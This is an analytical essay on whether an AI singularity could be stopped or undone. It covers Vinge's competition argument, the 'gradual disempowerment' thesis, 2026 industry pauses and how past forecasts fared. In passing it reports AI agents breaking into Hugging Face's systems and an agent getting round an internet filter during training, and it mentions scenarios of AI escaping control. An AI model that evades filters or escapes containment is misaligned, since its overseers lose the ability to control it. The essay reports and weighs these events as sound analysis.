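People can want to stop or undo a change without fully understanding it. Kurzweil's word "irreversibly" means there would be no way back, but the word alone doesn't explain why. There could be at least four reasons: people might die out, forget how to live without the new systems, depend on them too heavily to switch them off, or no longer want to return.

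### What could make the change permanent

Extinction is the hardest outcome to reverse. The last Pyrenean ibex, a Spanish wild goat, died in 2000. Three years later scientists cloned her from frozen cells, but the clone died within minutes of birth. To bring back humanity, some other being would need human genomes, a way to raise children and a reason to do it. The children would have no human adults to learn from, so they couldn't simply resume the way of life that had ended.

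People can also survive but lose skills and institutions. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had last made in 1989. It had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left, so relearning the process took years. A society that had let machines run its courts and laboratories for two generations would face the same problem on a much larger scale. If a profession stopped training recruits and its members were spread evenly over forty-year careers, half would retire within twenty years. Reversing the change would require good records, someone able to teach, and time to practise.

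Sometimes people know how to do without a technology but can't give it up without serious harm. Sri Lanka banned synthetic fertiliser in April 2021. Rice production fell by about a fifth in six months, and the government gave up most of the ban before the end of the year. Sri Lankans had farmed without such fertiliser for most of their history, but with far fewer people to feed. An economy that relied on AI to run its power grids and hospitals could be in the same position. It would need a working substitute before anyone switched the AI off.

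Finally, people may be able to undo the change but not want to. In 1704 raiders took seven-year-old Eunice Williams from her home in Massachusetts to a Mohawk village. Her father spent years trying to recover her, but she forgot her English, married a Mohawk man and chose to stay. People with artificial layers of cortex might similarly refuse to have them removed. Others would then have to persuade them or remove the layers by force, overriding their current wishes in favor of their earlier ones.

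Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines would probably be irreversible in practice. Going back would still be possible, but people's dependence on the technology would make it hard, and they might no longer want to. Turning back would be much easier after five years than after fifty.

### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge thought people would never get to decide beforehand whether to allow the singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He thought a ban would only give the advantages of automation to someone else.

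Vinge used the same reasoning against safety measures. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could use their results safely. Vinge expected the machines to escape. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

A simple calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. For either company, winning alone is worth 100, sharing the lead is worth 60 if both slow down and 50 if both race, and coming second is worth 10. If either company races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table gives one company's average result.

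| Chance of disaster | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Slow down: 60. Race: 90 | Slow down: 9. Race: 45 |
| 50% | Slow down: 60. Race: 50 | Slow down: 5. Race: 25 |

At a 10 per cent risk, racing is better for a company whatever its rival does, as Vinge expected. At 50 per cent, slowing down is better, but only if the company can be sure its rival will too. These numbers are invented, but they show that Vinge's conclusion doesn't follow from competition alone, because competitors have a reason to stop if they fear the result enough and can check on one another.

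Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge did not make this argument in his 1983 article but added it in 1993. They object that believing it helps make it true, because companies and states that think superhuman AI is coming anyway have a strong reason to build it first. If it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A belief can be self-fulfilling and still be correct. During a bank run, each depositor who expects the bank to fail is right to withdraw her money, although the bank fails only because everyone withdraws. Governments largely ended such runs by insuring deposits, which removed the reason to hurry. Fisher and Severini's objection therefore suggests that new institutions could make it safe for companies to stop, but it doesn't show that any single company could safely stop without them.

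Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, objects to talking about the singularity as if technology were creating itself. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, he argues that people make technology, and that treating it as an independent force hides their choices and their responsibility for them. Fisher and Severini similarly criticize Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who they say portrays technology as a powerful being with a fate of its own.

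Lanier is right that nothing in the process happens without people. Vinge partly agreed, writing that people set off the change and have some freedom over how it begins. But a traffic jam also consists entirely of drivers' choices, and no driver can end it by choosing differently. Lanier's objection shows that people are responsible for the process, but not whether they can act together to stop it.

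### Have states ever held a technology back?

Governments have restrained powerful technologies several times. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. Vinge's claim that banning a technology merely ensures someone else will develop it first is therefore false as a general rule.

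Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Inspectors have an easier job with nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium takes large and unusual plants.

Advanced AI resembles both cases. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers, which inspectors could monitor. But improvements in software keep reducing the computing power needed. If efficiency tripled every year, as in one estimate discussed earlier, in four years a company could match today's largest training run with about one eightieth of the computing power. Any fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore weaken each year. AI is also far more profitable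 than cloned babies or nuclear bombs, so a ban would face much more resistance.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone building a runaway machine or merging with one. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on.
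2. AI becomes cheaper or better at more and more of this work. Organisations that refuse to use it lose ground to those that don't.
3. As institutions need people less, people have less power over them. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a government with an automated army has less reason to fear that its soldiers will refuse an order.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Companies run largely by AI can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made news and entertainment can affect what voters want.
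5. Eventually people can't correct the system, because they would need the influence they have already lost.

This could happen even if no AI system wanted power and no single step looked like a mistake. Vinge quoted a brief version of this worry from Drexler, who suggested that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

States that rely on oil revenue give the argument some support, since many depend little on taxpayers and allow them little say in government. Norway is an important exception, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it put much of the income into a public fund. Pensioners also have considerable political influence in many countries, although they don't work. So people can keep power after others stop needing their labour, provided strong laws already protect them.

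Kulveit and colleagues can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its government and army. If AI did those jobs too, the laws would depend on systems that people might no longer be able to supervise. The argument is a plausible warning, but it doesn't show that the decline is inevitable. Much depends on whether people secure ownership and legal control of AI while institutions still need them.

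### 2026 as a test of restraint

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is much the same trap Vinge described. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

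The first pauses followed accidents, including one in which AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, according to its September account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

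In late September OpenAI announced another pause for its most capable models after an agent got round an internet filter during training, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 19 November the blogger Zvi was listing that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks and remain competitive, but they are not evidence that it could do so for a year.

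In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But they didn't all mean the same thing by it. *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India) reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Companies that did only this would still be competing to develop more capable models.

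The US government refused to slow the industry down. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and on the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. None of these steps limits the speed of development, though auditors could eventually help rivals trust one another enough to agree on a limit.

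Anthropic went further on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend), according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model gains its basic abilities. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

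In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that the company released new models on 9 November as usual. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were also due to buy them that day.

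The delay is evidence against the strongest form of Vinge's argument, because a leading company gave up time without an agreement from its rivals. But the delay was short, and the company decides when it ends. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours, but they instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He asks instead for a law binding every American company. According to Tech Trenches, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15 per cent, while a 90-day wait could double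 it.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to the wider strategy behind these proposals. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also pushes them to build more powerful systems faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

An American slowdown might slow Chinese AI too, although competition from China is the usual reason for thinking that a slowdown would achieve nothing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and published methods, and sometimes from stolen secrets. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on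 computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

That estimate assumes that Chinese companies couldn't replace what they now learn from others. Even so, it considerably weakens Vinge's argument. He assumed that rivals would overtake a competitor who stopped, but if the followers depend on the leader, they slow down too.

### Handing over one task at a time

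In November, the dispute over giving power to AI showed how hard it might be to say where control ends. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of a handover compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" and said not everyone who shares it thinks it would be good.

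NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the full reply in which Amodei complained that rival companies talk about human control while selling products that automate the same tasks as Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that, according to Anthropic's share filing, Claude made over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

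Amodei's distinction between letting AI govern and letting it do particular jobs is sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests it may be hard to maintain. People could keep making every political decision while automating one task after another, until they depended on AI for information, advice and the means of carrying out their decisions. The companies' shared opposition to a handover is therefore little evidence that they can prevent one. Zvi concludes, more radically, that if people can't build such systems without giving them power, perhaps they shouldn't build them.

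### People who decline to merge

Suppose most people merged with machines and some refused. The roughly 400,000 Amish in North America show that a community can live beside a much richer society and reject many of its technologies. Their churches decide which technologies to accept, and most of their children choose to stay. But they rely on outsiders for markets, hospitals and legal protection. Amish parents, for example, needed a 1972 US Supreme Court ruling to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

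The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, live much more separately and drive visitors away. They can do so partly because India forbids anyone to land there. In both cases the smaller group keeps its way of life on terms that a more powerful society sets and could change.

Unaltered people would also need land, food and energy, which the others might want. Suppose they started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and it grew by 2 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 10 per cent. After fifty years their share would be about 0.02 per cent, and others might outbid them for land. They could avoid this by owning part of the faster economy, but then they would need its courts, or whatever replaced them, to respect their property.

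People who refuse could be worse off well before that. According to Mills, Musk supports technology to amplify the brain so that people keep an advantage over AI. Those who refused it would be at a disadvantage to those who accepted it. A parent might reject an implant for herself but find it much harder to refuse one for a child who couldn't get a job without it. Communities of unaltered people would last longer if their members could still earn a living among themselves.

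Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such machines at all, a decision that companies have so far made for everyone. People who decline to merge would have the strongest complaint, since they would have to live with a change they had rejected.

Vinge wanted benign treatment for unaltered people, which might even include "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". If they only appeared to be masters, they could live comfortably and keep their families, customs and beliefs for as long as the greater minds wished. To keep that life on their own terms, people would need the power to refuse when those minds wanted something of theirs, such as their land.

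## Have the dated forecasts held, and has the transition begun?

Writers have been predicting dates for the singularity since 1965, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. In 2026, several leaders of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun, though most meant something much milder than Vinge or Kurzweil did.

### What became of the dates

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
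|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 | Didn't happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer to match the human brain by 2010 | The computing power came early, but the intelligence didn't come with it |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots as intelligent as people by about 2040 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Disputed |
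| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open, with three years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |

In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected personal computers to reach that speed by 2030. The hardware arrived well before he expected. A Japanese supercomputer was more than three times that fast in 2002, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card had reached the same speed as his estimate for the brain. Neither machine was remotely as intelligent as a person, because nobody knew how to write the software.

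Vinge's first date is harder to judge. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* points out that we are only a few years past that deadline. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030 using methods from the early 2020s, he could fairly say that the means existed in time.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third expected it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A date that far off is close enough to excite people but too distant to be proved wrong soon. Kurzweil deserves credit for keeping to 2029 since 1999. He told Science Friday that experts at a Stanford conference that year expected it to take a hundred years on average.

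### Who marks Kurzweil's predictions?

Kurzweil has rated his predictions as much more accurate than volunteer graders have. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and counted 127, or 86 per cent, as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they found about as many wrong as right. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of the book's statements about 2019, they judged more than half plainly false.

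Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would produce most written text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software worked fairly well by then, but nearly everyone still typed. The prediction therefore scores better if it is judged by whether the technology existed than by whether people used it that way. The drop in accuracy from his 2009 predictions to his 2019 ones is more worrying, because it suggests that his predictions get worse the further ahead he looks, and he published the 2045 date forty years ahead.

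For 2029, Kurzweil forecasts a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and one that can do anything a human can. In 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a much harder version, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. A machine could pass that version and still be unable to do many things people can.

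Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had based most of his predictions on his chart of computing power per dollar, which he called "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", though in 2001 he had argued that the line curved upwards. He quoted a 75-quadrillion-fold gain over 81 years, which amounts to a doubling about every year and a half. That is slower than the yearly doubling he had reported in 2001.

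He also said that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second. By his own figures, a dollar already bought 135 billion, so a trillion cost less than $8. A shortage of computing therefore can't have been holding AI back. If he meant a trillion per dollar, he didn't explain why that price should be the threshold.

He also forecasts that at some point between 2029 and 2035, scientific progress will start giving people back a full year of life expectancy each year. He thinks it already gives back about four months a year. That would add more than three years in a decade, but American life expectancy was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2013.

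### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) predicted when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date he thinks this is equally likely to happen before or after, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

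On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow the work down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

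Their biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They estimated dates in several ways, and most of the results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods extend recent trends at Anthropic, and one unusual year there could skew all of their results.

Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so much acceleration at under 4 per cent. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to check the measurement more closely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released richer data later in November and found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

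The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts rely too much on tidy tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks at the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems can complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict.

Forecasters who follow AI closely also disagree with one another and revise their own forecasts. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Eli Lifland's median for AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, and he now thinks 2027 is a serious possibility. Revising in both directions is better than always revising in one, but swings this large mean the latest date is very uncertain.

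Bigger panels give later dates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) considered AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts' median date was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

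The different definitions explain only part of the gap. AI could take over AI research before it could run a law firm, but Lifland and colleagues also expect AI to be able to do every white-collar job fairly soon. The panel answered before METR's report came out, and the institute thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on AI tests in 2025. Comparing those predictions with the 2025 results therefore gives some evidence about who is right, well before 2045. The boldest forecast can be checked by the end of 2027.

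### Vinge's symptoms

In his 1993 paper, Vinge also lists signs that the singularity is approaching. He expected critics of machine intelligence to keep getting good press for a while. People in other creative fields would come to share science-fiction writers' difficulty in seeing past the coming change. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until technological unemployment arrived. Ideas would also spread faster. He wrote that some ideas in the 1960s had taken decades to become familiar, while by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months.

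The critics received favorable press coverage. In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* rated the threat "minimal", partly because a superhuman AI might need quantum computing or fusion power. AI systems have since improved greatly without either.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that after OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, some mathematicians grieved for the loss of human achievement and wondered whether to go on working. Their difficulty is somewhat like that of science-fiction writers such as Vinge, except that the mathematicians can imagine the future well enough and fear they won't be needed in it.

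The evidence on jobs is mixed. AI now writes most of the code at some of the companies that make it, and coding is higher-level work. Kahn cites an analysis of census data in which the number of one-person firms rose by 20 per cent from 2025, while larger firms formed at roughly the same rate as before, perhaps because founders use AI instead of hiring. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in American employment data in August 2026. They did find an early sign of what Vinge described, since employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

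Some ideas now spread very quickly. Hobbyists, for example, put a fly's nervous system into video games within weeks of its publication. The idea of the singularity spread much more slowly. Vinge named the singularity in print in 1983, and no one announced it to a meeting of central bankers until more than forty years later.

None of these signs is specific to a singularity. Vinge gave no thresholds for them, and an ordinary industrial revolution would also automate skilled work and speed up the spread of ideas. He did offer one test that his theory could have failed. If machines could never do the design work, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. Processors' clock speeds stalled around 2005, but computing kept getting cheaper by other means, so on the whole his theory passed this test.

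### Who says that it has begun?

Musk said in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity, and repeated it on 22 July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said more cautiously on 20 May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that Hassabis described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

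The payments company Stripe told its investors on 19 August that the singularity had begun on 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture on the same claim on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok.

| Speaker | What the speaker pointed to | Vinge's superhuman intelligence? | Kurzweil's merger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI that is already superhuman at many things | In part | No |
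| Hassabis | AI agents, as a rehearsal for what is coming | Not yet | Not yet |
| Altman | AI that speeds up its own development | Not yet | No |
| Stripe's founders | A jump in the number of new firms | No | No |
| Clark | Faster science, with AI doing more of it | Its effects, not the thing itself | No |

Musk comes closest to Vinge, but he based his claim on AI being "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Vinge meant a mind greater than ours in general, and calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without meeting that standard. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, who say there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child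 can do.

Altman had made much the same announcement a year before, in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He opened by saying that we were past the event horizon, but described only a "larval version" of self-improvement. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that some would choose to "plug in". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this gradual change with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. If the change is gradual enough, almost any new product could count as a sign of it.

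Stripe has the loosest definition. TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) reports that the company called the word "fuzzy" in its letter and used it for a turning point in long-term trends, above all "a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation". The number of businesses incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, but neither Vinge nor Kurzweil would have called a boom in start-ups a singularity.

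Clark's claim deserves more attention because he gave an argument for it. Asianet Newsable (2026) quotes him as saying that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He described a loop in which AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and better technology allows more capable AI. Two days later, in his newsletter *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote more cautiously that we are in the early stages.

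Kahn reports that Clark credited Vinge with defining the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. This definition includes the consequence Vinge described but leaves out its cause, the superhuman mind, which he called the essence of the matter. Clark also thinks that the singularity has already started and that machines cannot yet design their own successors without people. According to Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, if pressed, he names 2028 as the year they will be able to.

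His economic example is also milder than it sounds. In an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, American output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is a little over 9 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every eight years, whereas Hanson's next growth mode would double the economy in weeks. Growth of 9 per cent would be astonishing for a rich country, but China grew about that fast for three decades.

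People who believe the transition has begun sometimes cite how often companies release new models. Shivam lists the gaps between Anthropic's releases as 444 days, then 186, then 73. If each gap had kept shrinking to two-fifths of the last, the company would have released infinitely many models within another seven weeks. Instead, the gaps averaged about 60 days in 2026. These figures also measure how quickly companies ship products, which is only loosely related to how much the products improve.

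None of these announcements includes a claim that people have merged with machines or that human existence is ending. Kahn notes that Musk and Altman have both said people will eventually need to merge with computers to keep control of superintelligent machines. Present brain implants restore lost abilities, so they would give the two men little basis for announcing that such a merger has happened.

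### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he didn't believe the threshold had been met, and doubted that Altman did either. As Shivam explains, Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, but only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Both men assume the older meaning of "singularity", so they are correcting Altman's wording more than his view of the facts.

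James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, sided with Altman, citing the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI agents were still trying to complete a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. The break-in was a serious failure of control, but it didn't show that a machine could choose its own purposes or survive without its makers.

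Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. In March he had said that AI had in effect already reached human level. The two remarks are compatible, since he could believe that AI matches people and still doubt that it will far surpass them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, complained in his newsletter that none of the speakers had said what they meant. He doubts that there will ever be a single magic moment, and says that if there is one, it won't come this decade, which contradicts Vinge's deadline of 2030. He also wrote that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that greed is the main reason they don't. Clark agrees that AI is still under human control, according to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*, but thinks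 only a few years remain to add safeguards.

Bostrom replied that he sees only "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because today's systems don't keep learning from their work. He compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". But he added that we might pass the point of no return without noticing, just as someone falling into a large enough black hole feels nothing special at the event horizon.

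Whether we could cross without noticing depends on what we are crossing. Kurzweil's merger would be hard to miss, since people would know whether their thoughts ran partly in the cloud. A loop of machines designing better machines would show up in companies' records, at least to those allowed to see them. A point of no return could pass unnoticed, because it depends on what people will be able to do later. We could have working off switches today and already be committed to a course on which nobody will ever use them. Bostrom's comparison is a good reason not to be reassured by daily life seeming normal, but it isn't evidence that the crossing has happened.

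### Money and the end of the world

Nearly everyone who made the announcement had a financial interest in it. Stripe's letter accompanied its purchase of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for a reported $7.5 billion or more. TechSpot says Stripe also used the claim to argue for staying private. When Clark spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026) gives Clark's fortune as $15.5 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent above their offer price when trading began on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

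The sceptics have interests too. Huang sells chips and would lose business if fear of AI led governments to restrict it, and Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting the companies. And not all the alarming forecasts help to sell AI. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two and thinks companies should probably slow down now, although he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A speaker's interests are a reason to rely less on their word and more on evidence that outsiders can check.

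The British philosopher John Gray argues that the idea of the singularity repeats religious beliefs about the end of the world. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) he placed Kurzweil in a tradition with Victorian researchers who hoped to prove that the dead live on, and with Bolshevik "God-builders" who hoped science would conquer death. Kurzweil's version does resemble those beliefs, since it promises an approaching transformation, freedom from the body and an escape from death. He would be 97 when it came. Altman's remark that he had been waiting for this his whole life could also have come from someone who believed the last days were near.

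The usual answer is that an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began in a single dense "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but later evidence confirmed its main point, that the universe expanded from a hot, dense state. Gray's comparison likewise can't show whether machines will surpass people.

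The comparison is still useful as a warning about how people judge evidence. Someone who longs for or dreads a transformation may accept a weak argument for it and forget earlier forecasts that failed. The comparison fits Kurzweil's promise of longer life better than Vinge's essay, which offers no salvation and treats human extinction as possible. It also fits the AI Futures Project's forecasts less well, because the project's members publish their methods and have moved their dates both earlier and later when the evidence changed.
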